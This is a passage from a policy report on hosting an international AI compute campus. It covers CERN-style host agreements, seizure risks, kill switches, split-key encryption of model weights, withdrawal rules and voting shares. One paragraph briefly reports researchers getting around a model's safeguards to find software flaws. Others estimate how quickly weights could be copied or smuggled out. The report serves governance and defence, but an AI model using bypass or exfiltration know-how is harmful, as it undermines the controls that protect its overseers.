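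Before accepting a campus, the joint body should run the kind of work it plans to do there. Bayarte and Bhargava recommend agreeing on simple tests of power density, cooling and electrical equipment before a partner contributes a site, because refitting an old site often costs as much as building a new one. They also advise tying large payments to verified milestones. The joint body could hold back part of the price until all passwords are changed and all consents are signed. If a party still refused to sign when the cap took effect, the operator would have to switch off the chips above the limit until that party signed.

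## Writing the host agreement and guarding against seizure

After a successful handover, the joint body would control every machine at Abilene, but the machines would still be in Texas. American police could close the gate, and American officials could give orders to every company that supplied the site. A host agreement, the treaty or contract that sets the joint body's rights and immunities on the host state's territory, would make a seizure unlawful but not physically difficult. Some planners would therefore add technical guards, such as switches that let other states turn off the chips.

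### CERN's agreements with Switzerland and France

CERN is the best working model, because it has run expensive machines in its host states since the 1950s. Its agreement with Switzerland, *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne* (1955), has 31 short articles. The last column of the table is inference.

| Subject | CERN's position in Switzerland | What an AI campus would need in addition |
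|---|---|---|
| Legal personality (Article 1) | Switzerland recognises CERN as an international body with legal capacity | Very little |
| Premises (Article 3) | No Swiss official may enter without the Director-General's consent | A ban on entering the machines over the network |
| Property (Article 6) | Immune from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation | Cover for leased chips, cryptographic keys and model weights |
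| Tax (Article 8) | No federal, cantonal or communal tax on the buildings it owns and uses, but it pays for public services | Exemption from Texan as well as federal taxes |
| Foreign staff (Article 12) | Swiss immigration limits don't apply to delegates, staff or invited people of any nationality | Permission to work on controlled technology after entering |
| Policing (Article 23) | CERN helps the Swiss authorities enforce police rules and prevent abuse of immunity | Rules for investigating theft of weights |
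| Disputes (Article 28) | A tribunal of three decides | Power to issue an order within a day or two |

The property clause is strong, but it protects only CERN's own property. If a joint body copied the clause but leased its chips to spread the cost, the chips might be open to seizure as the leasing company's property.

Switzerland and CERN each appoint one member of the tribunal, and those two choose a president. If they disagree, the President of the International Court of Justice chooses one. The parties agreed to set up the tribunal as soon as the agreement took effect, so that neither could delay a case by refusing to create it.

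CERN's laboratory stood right on the French border, and France also became a host in 1965, when it leased CERN another 40 hectares for a symbolic rent. Taittinger (1972), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, explains to the French Senate why the government then revised the agreement. France had promised another 411 hectares for a new underground accelerator, so it extended CERN's legal status from the leased site to the whole country. CERN may make its own internal rules for the site. The ban on entry covers only buildings, fenced land and underground installations, an interpretation Switzerland also adopted in 1973.

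The authorities of each CERN host country have jurisdiction on their own side of the border, with police operations as the main exception, according to the French Sénat. CERN also lists separate agreements with its hosts on leases, radiation safety, contractors and emergencies. The one on emergency services dates only from 2016, according to the Swiss government's *Signing of the agreement between Switzerland, France and CERN on mutual support* (2016). The hosts' promises applied only within their own borders, so CERN ran into costly tax problems with equipment that crossed other countries on its way to the laboratory. It needed a further protocol with all its members to solve them. A joint body that shipped chips between several members would need a similar protocol from the start.

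Article 26 of the Swiss agreement weakens all these protections by reserving Switzerland's right to take any useful precaution for its own security. The government must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow so that they can agree on how to protect CERN's interests, but it doesn't have to ask first. Article XXII of the French agreement is similar. A later three-way agreement between CERN and its hosts cites both clauses in its preamble, so they have also served as a basis for negotiated rules. The clauses have been tolerable at a physics laboratory that does no military work and publishes its results, but at a frontier AI campus the host could find a security reason to intervene in almost any month.

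No host is likely to sign without such a clause. Negotiators could narrow it, however, so that the host may stop the machines in an emergency but not run them. The United States could then protect itself from a dangerous model, but it would not gain the use of a million H100-equivalents by declaring an emergency.

Geography also gives CERN some protection against seizure. Its largest accelerator crosses the French-Swiss border, and neither host could do much with only its own part of the ring. An AI campus split across a border would lack this protection, because each half would still work as a smaller campus.

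### What American law would need

A 1945 law, the International Organizations Immunities Act, lets the US president grant immunities by executive order to an international organisation that the country has joined by treaty or act of Congress. These immunities protect the organisation's property from search and confiscation, but the president can also revoke them, so they offer little protection against the president. The Act exempts the organisation from federal property taxes but not from Texan ones. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, people can also sue such organisations over their commercial activities, which would probably include selling computing time.

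The 1947 agreement on the United Nations headquarters in New York is stronger. Federal, state and local officials may not enter without the Secretary-General's consent, and the UN can make rules for the site that override American law. If the electricity or water supply is in danger, American authorities must treat the UN's needs as equal to those of essential federal agencies. A campus that draws 824 megawatts for its computers alone would need a similar clause. But when Congress approved the agreement, it reserved the United States' right to safeguard its own security, much as Switzerland did.

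In 1987 Congress ordered the closure of the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission to the UN. The UN asked for arbitration under the headquarters agreement, and the American government refused. The International Court of Justice advised in April 1988 that the United States had to arbitrate. Two months later an American judge kept the mission open by ruling that Congress had not clearly meant to override the agreement. If Congress had been clearer, the mission would probably have closed, because a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty in American courts.

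For Abilene, Congress would therefore have to pass a law that gave the joint body its status directly, so that no president could revoke it alone. The law would also have to override Texas taxes and police powers, let foreign staff enter and work on the hardware, and exempt the campus from export controls. A later Congress could still repeal the law, but the law could make repeal expensive, for example by promising the other members full repayment if it happened.

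### Data embassies

A few governments already have rights inside data centres abroad. Estonia, worried about cyberattacks and invasion, signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep backup copies of important state records in a Luxembourg government data centre. Luxembourg's officials need permission to enter the Estonian area, and they may not search its servers. This arrangement is called a data embassy.

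Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a broader draft law for comment in April 2025. It would allow three kinds of "hub". In the first, a foreign government could have a data centre for its own use, under its own law and with immunities agreed by treaty. In the second, an outside operator could run the hub under a foreign state's law, with that state's agreement. In the third, an ordinary provider in Saudi Arabia would store customers' data under a chosen foreign law, and Saudi courts would help carry out the foreign courts' orders.

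The World Economic Forum promotes digital embassies for AI. The Sociable's *Land, energy, water for data centers are ‘non-negotiable prerequisites’* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Forum managing director Cathy Li telling the Davos meeting that digital embassies let countries use infrastructure abroad while "retaining control over data, compute, and governance". The guest can keep control of its data by encrypting it, but it has much less control over computing power because the host still supplies the land, energy and water.

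Estonia can accept this dependence on Luxembourg because it keeps the original records at home. If Luxembourg took the servers, Estonia would lose only a backup, which Luxembourg could not easily read. If a host seized an AI campus, the joint body would lose its main machine, and the host could wipe the disks and start using the chips immediately. The data embassy is therefore a useful precedent for wording a host agreement but a weak one for enforcing it.

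### Legal claims and actual control

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains why a legal claim to a data centre may not bring control of it. A state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad, so several states can have valid claims to the same data centre. Which state prevails depends on its power to enforce orders, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

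Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 48 per cent of total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 56 per cent by value. The true share may well be higher, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the total value. The figures are rough because the data end in 2024 and include planned projects.

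Given this finding, placing some of a joint body's machines outside the United States would protect it much better if a non-American company ran them. If Oracle ran a converted campus in Germany, Germany would have a claim to it because of its location, and the United States would have one because Oracle is American. An order from Washington to Oracle's headquarters might stop the campus before any German official heard about it.

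### The June 2026 export control order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring every foreign national from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered the company's foreign employees, and the letter did not detail the security concern.

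Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. American customers lost access too, although the letter did not mention them.

The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to its models and a "significant compute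 allocation" for testing and research.

The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the controls ended after 18 days.

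A joint body would be far more exposed to such an order than Anthropic was. Most of its engineers at Abilene might be foreign nationals, so a similar letter could send them home the same evening and leave only the American staff to run the machines. An agreement like CERN's would not help much. It guarantees that foreign staff can enter the country and that publications can cross the border, but it does not cover whether foreign engineers may work on the equipment.

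The host also gained from issuing a legally doubtful order, since the company ended up promising it computing time. A joint body that wanted to resume work quickly would have the same reason to bargain, and the other members would bear the loss.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the export control order was hard to sustain because similar abilities remained available elsewhere. A host that closed a converted campus would face less pressure to reverse its decision. Under a facility cap, the campus might be the only site of its size, so fewer users would complain that a competitor's product was still on sale.

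US officials still find the method attractive. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, recommended it in October, as indicated by the title of Stan (2026), *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. The government has since developed a wider system for approving new models but has not published its rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, lists as unknown whether those rules prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Anyone drafting a host agreement would need to know, because a joint body consists largely of foreign governments.

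### Power, police and suppliers

An export order is only one of the host's options. The estimates in this table are inferences for a campus like Abilene.

| What the host could do | How soon it would stop the work | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Order foreign staff off the machines | The same day | An exemption in the law that implements the treaty |
| Cut the grid supply and the gas | Minutes | Priority supply, as at the UN headquarters |
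| Close the gates | Days, as shifts ended and parts ran out | A ban on entry, with joint guards inside |
| Forbid suppliers to help | Weeks | A stock of spare parts and a second maintenance company |
| Refuse visas | Months | Free entry for staff, as at CERN |

Some of these powers have legitimate uses, which makes them harder to forbid. A 2025 Texas law requires new customers that draw 75 megawatts or more to accept disconnection in a grid emergency. An air-quality inspector can stop a gas turbine that violates its permit. A host could use either power to pressure the joint body and deny any political motive. The agreement could require independent engineers to confirm an emergency within a day or so, with compensation if they found none.

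The host government may find it easiest to apply pressure through suppliers, because it only has to write to companies subject to its laws. Amazon's role in June shows how quickly this can work. At Abilene, Nvidia supplies the chips and much of the software that keeps them running. A joint body could store a year's worth of spare parts, but it would still depend on Nvidia for security updates.

To use the campus itself, the host would have to keep the electricity on, send in its own engineers and either obtain the passwords or reinstall the software. Technical guards are mainly meant to prevent this kind of takeover.

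### Guards in Forethought's plan

Forethought proposes three guards against the United States taking full control of the data centres once they have produced AGI. Its project would have nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding state would have access to shut-off switches, and, "if technically feasible", the model weights would be encrypted so that six of the nine founders had to agree to unlock them. The attached draft treaty includes the equal division of computing power but not the switches or the encryption, so negotiators would have to add those.

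#### Half the computing power abroad

Placing half the machines in other countries requires no new technology. If the United States seized its half, the other founders would still have the other half. Barnard and colleagues reasoned the same way about atomic plants in 1946. But most of the campuses available for conversion are American. To match Abilene, the founders would need another million H100-equivalents abroad, roughly a third of the total outside the United States and China on the figures above.

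The founders could instead move half of Abilene's chips to other founders' territory. That would leave about 510,000 H100-equivalents in Texas, just above the illustrative cap of 500,000. Removing a few more racks would bring the campus under the cap, so there would be no oversized campus left to convert.

#### Shut-off switches

As the operator, Oracle can presumably turn off the machines at Abilene today. The founders would need a switch that still worked when the host was trying to disable it. A stop signal would fail, because the host could cut the cable before the signal arrived. A safer design would give each chip a licence that expired after, say, 24 hours unless the founders renewed it. Cutting the cable would then stop the chips, although an ordinary network failure lasting more than a day would too.

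No chips in general use have such licences secured against an owner who can open the case. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that some researchers imagine treaty members holding the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, but assumes that members will not have this ability.

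A weaker version is possible with current technology. The servers could fetch a decryption key from abroad each time they started, so a host that seized and restarted them could not read the disks. The host could still erase everything and install its own software, so the other founders would lose the chips even though the data was protected.

#### Split weights

Splitting a key among several holders is an old and reliable technique. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To require six of nine founders, the joint body would first encrypt the weights with a secret number *k*, and then choose a random curve that starts at *k*:

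*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> + *a*<sub>3</sub>*x*<sup>3</sup> + *a*<sub>4</sub>*x*<sup>4</sup> + *a*<sub>5</sub>*x*<sup>5</sup>

The first founder would receive *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on. Any six points determine the whole curve and therefore *k*. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, five points give no information about *k*. The managers of the internet's address system protect a backup of their master key in a similar way, so that any five of seven keyholders can recover it.

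The weak point is that a model can't run while its weights are locked. Once six founders agreed to start it, the machines would unlock the weights and use them for weeks. Training has the same problem, since the weights change constantly and exist on the machines from the first day. Some processors keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it, but in October 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing under $1,000. They needed physical access, which a host state would have.

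A shut-off switch would help here, because turning off the power clears the unlocked copy of the model from memory and leaves the host with encrypted disks. But the founders would have to act quickly, because a 400-gigabit-per-second link, the kind that connects machines inside an AI data centre, could copy two terabytes of weights in about 40 seconds. Encryption and the switch together could stop a host from continuing to use the campus, but probably not from copying the model if it had planned the theft.

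### How many founders should have to agree

If any one of nine founders could stop the campus, a single mistake would be enough. Suppose that each founder has a 2 per cent chance a year of stopping it wrongly, because of a false alarm or a domestic quarrel, and that these mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year is:

1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.17

That is about one wrongful stop every six years. If *m* founders had to agree, the chance that at least *m* of them made the mistake in the same year would be the sum, from *j* = *m* to 9, of:

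(9 choose *j*) × 0.02<sup>*j*</sup> × 0.98<sup>9−*j*</sup>

Requiring more founders to agree also makes the safeguard less likely to work in a real seizure. The United States would not vote to stop its own takeover, which leaves eight founders. They would have to notice in time and be willing to defy their most powerful ally. The last two columns show the chance that enough of them would act, if each acted independently with a probability of 50 or 20 per cent.

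| Founders who must agree | Wrongful stop in a year | Seizure stopped, if each acts with 50% probability | Seizure stopped, if each acts with 20% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 99.6% | 83% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 96% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 86% | 20% |
| 6 | Practically zero | 14% | 0.1% |

If allies are fairly bold, requiring two founders to trigger the switch looks best, since it prevents most wrongful stops and reduces protection only slightly. If they are timid, the same requirement cuts protection from 83 to 50 per cent. Timid allies seem the more realistic assumption today, given how heavily these countries depend on American defence. A two-thirds rule is reasonable for unlocking weights but would make the switch nearly useless.

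Assuming that the founders make mistakes independently understates the risk of a wrongful stop at the higher thresholds. Five of the nine founders share intelligence closely, so the same false report could convince several of them at once. At the extreme, if all nine always made the same mistake together, the chance of a wrongful stop would be 2 per cent regardless of how many had to agree. However, the formula also overstates the risk because it counts any mistakes made in the same year, while the founders would have to make them at nearly the same time to cause a wrongful stop.

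The founders could also reduce the damage from each mistake by letting any one of them stop the campus for three days but requiring three to agree to a longer stop. At commercial prices of close to $2 billion a month, a three-day stop at a gigawatt campus would cost around $200 million in sales, or about $33 million a year on average at the 17 per cent rate, which is small compared with the price of a $31 billion campus. A campus that served hospitals would need a backup elsewhere. Each founder should probably have only one such stop a year, so that nobody could use the threat to win other arguments.

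### Espionage by members' staff

Forethought accepts that a project with more member states may be harder to secure. Each member would send delegates and engineers, some of whom might work for their country's intelligence service. During the Second World War, the Americans relied on British vetting when they admitted the physicist Klaus Fuchs to Los Alamos as part of the British mission, and he passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

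Immunities like CERN's would make it easier to steal model weights from an AI campus. Under Article 14 of CERN's agreement with Switzerland, members' delegates can send and receive documents in sealed bags, and the authorities may not seize their personal luggage. A pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes, so a delegate with access to the machines could carry out a model that had cost billions to train. Staff also have immunity for their official acts. This wouldn't cover stealing weights, and the Director-General must lift immunity that obstructs justice, but the weights would be abroad by the time that happened.

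The joint body should therefore keep delegates out of the data halls and have its own guards search everyone who leaves the halls, whatever their rank. Guards from the host state would be a poor choice because they could be spies too. The joint body could also require two people from different countries for any action that exposes the weights, since two people from the same country might both be following orders from home.

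Slow outside connections would help protect model weights from theft at a campus that only trained models. At 10 megabits per second, two terabytes of weights would take more than 18 days to send, which would give inspectors time to notice. A campus that served models to millions of users would need far more capacity, and a thief could hide weights in the traffic.

The host would have the best opportunities for espionage because it could tap the cables and recruit local technicians. Even the CERN agreement lets Switzerland call up Swiss staff for military service, except for a short agreed list of people exempted because of their work. A joint body at Abilene would probably hire many Americans, and no clause could ensure that all of them put the joint body first.

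### The campus as a military target

Adversaries may increasingly target data centres to harm their rivals, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Admitting China to the joint body would make a Chinese attack less likely but would not restrain states outside the body.

How the campus is used also affects whether it can lawfully be attacked. Under the laws of war, a civilian building becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A single defence contract could put the civilian status of all eight buildings at Abilene in doubt if the work moved among them. CERN's founding convention forbids military work, and a joint body could copy that rule and let outsiders check the job logs. The rule might not stop an enemy that feared the models,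 but it would remove the easiest legal excuse for an attack.

Only the host is likely to have air-defence missiles and radar around the site, but soldiers who can keep an enemy out can also seize the campus for their own government. Spreading the machines over several countries reduces both risks, since one strike or seizure would affect only some of them. It also means more buildings and cables to protect.

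### Leaving the agreement

Switzerland and CERN can each end their agreement with two years' notice if they fail to agree on a revision. Finke recommends four months for a treaty that limits the computation used to train AI. In his scenario, NATO's members and China have signed. A state outside the treaty that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The signatories would need to be able to leave the treaty in time to stay ahead.

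Finke bases the four-month notice period on construction times. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months to build, while the fastest large one so far took about four. A signatory that gave notice when an outsider began building would therefore be free to leave the agreement by the time the outsider could start training. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. Finke adds that the period might need to change if construction became faster or if signatories could learn of new capacity in advance.

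He also thinks an easy exit could make the treaty stronger. States' views of AI's risks may change quickly, and a state that can't leave lawfully is more likely to cheat. Treaties that limit nuclear weapons often let a member leave if it explains the extraordinary events that forced it to. These exit clauses have not prevented disputes. For example, the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

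The host of a converted campus would already have a finished data centre, so the other members couldn't count on the four months that Finke says it takes to build one. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, Abilene could perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about 28 days, and Forethought's draft treaty requires permission above that level. If the United States left and kept the machines running, the other members could face a rival frontier model within a month.

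The campus would therefore need separate rules for withdrawal. A member that was not the host could leave after four months but would remain bound by secrecy, as under the Urenco treaty. The host could also leave the cap after four months, but it would have to respect the joint body's rights at the campus for two years, as Switzerland would at CERN. The joint body could use the first day to remove the weights and the rest of the period to find new halls for the chips. Moving Abilene's roughly 5,600 racks in four months would mean moving about 47 a day. A removal company could do that, but the racks would be unusable without a powered building to house them.

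The host might prefer to buy the chips, so the agreement should fix the price formula in advance. Until the host had paid, frontier training runs at the site would stop and the other members would keep their switches. Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, which Finke quotes, members of such a treaty may leave only if they all consent, if they originally meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A host that wanted its campus back would argue that the treaty implies this right, and it would already control access to the site.

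## Setting votes, costs and access to computing

A host agreement protects the joint body from its host, but the members must also agree on who votes, who pays and who uses the machines. A state's votes and computing time need not match its payments. It could pay for half of a campus and have one vote among thirty, or pay nothing and still receive computing time. CERN and Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought models its plan, made nearly opposite choices, and each ran expensive equipment for decades.

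### One state, one vote at CERN

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state one vote in the governing council, regardless of how much it pays. A simple majority decides ordinary questions. Approving the budget requires two-thirds of the members voting, and admitting a new state requires unanimity. Members pay in proportion to national income, though the council may cap any member's share.

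Each CERN member has one vote, but their contributions differ widely. According to CERN, its 25 members will contribute 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026, of which Germany pays 20.4 per cent and Estonia 0.17 per cent, a ratio of about 120 to 1. The 17 members that pay least contribute 23 per cent of the total between them, but have enough votes to pass a budget against the other eight.

Germany can accept this because being outvoted at CERN means, at worst, paying for a detector it didn't want. Large sums still strain the arrangement. Feresin (2026) reports in *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* that funding for CERN's proposed $19 billion collider is still not settled, and a German research ministry official called the plan unaffordable in 2024.

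A gigawatt AI campus would cost more than twice as much as that collider. CERN's members contribute roughly $1.5 billion a year, so they would need about 29 years to pay for a $44 billion campus. Running one would cost $8.5 billion a year by Epoch AI's estimate, between five and six times what they contribute now. If Forethought's nine founders adopted CERN's rules, the United States would pay around 60 per cent of the bill, based on GDP, but have one vote in nine. An American president seems unlikely to sign that, and the United States has never been a full member of CERN.

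Some of CERN's smaller rules would work well for an international AI campus. A state that joins CERN late makes a special payment towards equipment already bought, which lowers the other members' later contributions. Members can also choose which programmes to fund, and on many questions about a programme, only the members that fund it vote. A state that disliked frontier training could join the campus and fund only its public services. It should still have a vote on safety, since it would share the danger from a training run it had refused to fund.

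CERN's break with Russia shows how long it can take to end a partner's access. Russia was an observer, not a member, and formal cooperation went back to 1967, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*. CERN suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine (Physics Today, 2024). But the cooperation agreement ran for five years at a time, and CERN (2023) announced that it would let the agreement expire on 30 November 2024. Roughly 500 scientists at Russian institutions lost access to the facilities only when it expired (Chemistry World, 2024).

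The final break came nearly 33 months after the suspension, more than half the working life of an AI chip. A joint body should therefore give outsiders access for a year at a time and keep the right to suspend that access the same day. Removing a full member would be harder, because it would also own part of the machines.

### Intelsat and the price of American membership

Intelsat is in some ways a closer match for AI than a physics laboratory, because communications satellites were both commercially promising and strategically sensitive in the early 1960s. The United States could have built the system alone, but Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) finds that the country chose a shared one without serious pressure from its allies. The United States wanted a quick victory in the space race, influence in developing countries, and a way to prevent a monopoly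 by the telephone company AT&T.

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company. The president chose three of its fifteen directors. Comsat held the share and cast the votes of the United States, the strongest member of Intelsat, and it also managed the satellites on behalf of all the members.

The founders signed interim terms in August 1964, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member's quota set both its share of the costs and its votes, and the American quota was 61 per cent. (Forethought's history gives 60.1, but the nineteen quotas in the annex add up to 100 only with 61.) States that joined later could together hold no more than 17 per cent, which kept the American quota just above half.

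Important decisions, such as the budget and the type of satellite, needed a total that exceeded the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 points. The United States could therefore block any of these decisions, but to pass one it needed the support of, for example, Britain and France. If the members had not agreed on certain urgent matters after sixty days, the margin fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had a combined quota of exactly 8.5 points, so the United States could then approve a launch with their votes, and the Europeans could only delay it.

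In return, the United States promised to renegotiate, and the interim agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans thought they would have more bargaining power later. The Americans cared most about the early choices, above all the type of satellite, and were willing to give up some influence afterwards.

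The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), reduced American control considerably. No member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board, regardless of how much it used the satellites. A substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four board members, or the agreement of all but three board members, however many votes those three held. The second option allowed the rest of the board to overrule the United States and two allies. Comsat lost its role as manager by 1979.

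The treaty took effect in February 1973, after two-thirds of the states, holding two-thirds of the quotas, had accepted it, according to the United Nations (1981). The United States could therefore have blocked the new terms, but it accepted them, having already got the satellites it wanted.

Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Forethought attributes this largely to richer members losing interest. Fibre-optic cables and regional satellites competed with Intelsat, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the US government's political motive for supporting it. A later version of the treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, refers to the satellites as the company's and defines a "lifeline connectivity obligation", meant to protect customers who depended on the old service.

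Better algorithms could make an AI campus less valuable to its members, as fibre-optic cables did with Intelsat's satellites. If sites below the cap could do the same work, the richer members would have little reason to keep paying, and some would suggest selling the campus. The founding treaty should therefore require any buyer to bring the site under the cap. Otherwise the sale could give a company the oversized campus that the members had spent years keeping out of private hands.

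Under CERN's rules, a dominant member would pay the most but have the same vote as everyone else. Intelsat's early rules gave the United States control during the years it cared about most, so it had good reason to join. Its allies accepted because they could not build a rival system and expected to gain influence over time. The same deal looks worse for allies in AI, where the leader's advantage may grow. They would need their strongest rights at the beginning, when the United States would be least inclined to grant them.

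### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

In Forethought's plan, the nine founders would invite other states, including China, to buy shares. Companies worth more than $1 trillion could invest too, but only states would vote. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and would own the resulting models.

The table applies the plan to a $44 billion campus. It assumes that investors pay in proportion to their shares and also cover the free 10 per cent, which Forethought does not specify.

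| Shareholder | Equity | Votes | Payment for the campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes | $25.4 billion |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes | $7.3 billion |
| States in good standing | 10% | Unclear | Nothing |
| Later investors | 23% | States only | $11.2 billion |

A state is in good standing if it has not trained models above the project's limit without permission or attacked a member. Half of the free 10 per cent would be divided equally among these states and the other half in proportion to their populations. If every state outside the nine founders qualified, India would hold about 1 per cent of the project and a very small country about 0.03 per cent.

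Members would give up frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty is slightly less strict than the summary of the plan, because it allows runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations if the project approves them and inspectors confirm that the model won't be able to meaningfully automate AI research. A site exactly at the illustrative cap could perform that many operations in about 58 days, so the project would also have to monitor sites below the cap.

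Ordinary decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make all of them alone, and the other founders' 15 per cent could not change the outcome. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. They include choosing the company that builds the models, setting limits on the models' aims, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. Dividing up computing time and starting a particular training run are not on the list of major decisions, although training runs would have to follow a safety policy that two-thirds had approved.

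In the main text of the plan, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States and its four closest intelligence partners, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would be one short. The other four founders, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included for their role in the chip supply chain and could block a decision if all four opposed it. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

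That omission matters because companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only the remaining 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52 of those 77 points. The table assumes that only shares whose owners can vote count towards the total.

| Who owns the 23% for sale | Do states in good standing vote? | American share of the votes |
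|---|---|---|
| Other states | Yes | 52 of 100, or 52% |
| Other states | No | 52 of 90, or 58% |
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 52 of 77, or 67.5% |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 52 of 67, or 78% |

At 67.5 per cent, the United States would pass the two-thirds test without any other state. If states in good standing could vote, it would pass the test after all the shares were sold only if companies had bought at least 22 of the 23 points. But the project would sell those shares in stages, and nobody would own them on its first day, so the United States would have its two-thirds immediately. It could then use the draft treaty's amendment rule to change the voting system itself.

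Negotiators could prevent this by counting non-voting and unsold shares in the total, which would leave the United States at 52 per cent. The United States would then need nearly all of the other founders' votes, or support from other states. Intelsat's old requirement of a margin over the largest member would also work. The simplest correction is to restore the founders' test to the treaty. Forethought plainly intended the test to apply, since the plan describes it as a meaningful constraint on American power.

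The plan favours the founders even with the founders' test. They hold 67 per cent, just over two-thirds. If China bought every share for sale and every state in good standing voted with it, together they would have 33 per cent and still could not stop a united group of founders. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* defends the large American share in a footnote as possibly the best feasible option if the United States would not accept less. In another footnote, the author reports becoming more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

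### Crediting the host for its campus

In Forethought's proposal, members would mostly contribute money. In a conversion, one member may bring a campus worth more than all the other members' cash, and that member's votes would then depend on how the others valued the campus.

Intelsat faced a small version of this problem, because Comsat had spent money on the satellite system before the 1964 agreement. The other members reimbursed Comsat for their shares of that spending, with interest. After 1973, whenever shares changed, the members settled up using the original cost of the equipment minus depreciation and debts. An AI campus could use the later formula.

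Suppose that the host contributes the two-year-old gigawatt campus from the earlier example, worth $30.1 billion if its chips last five years. The joint body takes over $9 billion of loans, and the other members put in $20 billion in cash. If each dollar of credit carries the same voting weight, the host's position depends heavily on the valuation:

| Value credited to the host | Amount | Host's share of the votes |
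|---|---|---|
| Original cost | $44 billion | 69% |
| Cost less depreciation | $30.1 billion | 60% |
| Cost less depreciation and loans | $21.1 billion | 51% |

The same campus would give the host two-thirds control on the first line and a bare majority on the last. Crediting the host with the original cost would be unfair, because its companies have already used the chips for two years. Deducting the loans is fair, provided that the joint body takes them over.

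The credit should also shrink as the chips age. Leaving the loans aside, the host starts with 60 per cent of the votes. Three years later, its chips have no book value, its buildings and power equipment are worth $9.3 billion, and the joint body needs $30 billion of new chips. The other members' $20 billion pays for two-thirds of them, if user charges have covered the running costs in the meantime. The host then has 49 per cent of the votes if it pays the remaining $10 billion, or 24 per cent if the others pay it.

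A host could accept this for the same reason the United States accepted Intelsat's interim terms. The host would have the most influence in the first few years and could see in advance how that influence would decline. It could also keep its influence by paying. Intelsat's 1964 agreement had a similar rule for spending beyond the first $200 million. No member had to contribute, but one that declined could lose part of its quota to those that paid.

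Private ownership complicates the credit for contributed chips. If Oracle contributed the chips at Abilene directly, it would receive non-voting shares under Forethought's rules, and the United States would get no votes for the chips. The US government would probably insist on buying the chips first or on voting with Oracle's shares, much as Comsat voted for the United States at Intelsat. The second option would give the government votes it had not paid for, so the other members should ask for something in exchange, such as a 40 per cent limit on any member's vote.

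### Dividing the computing time

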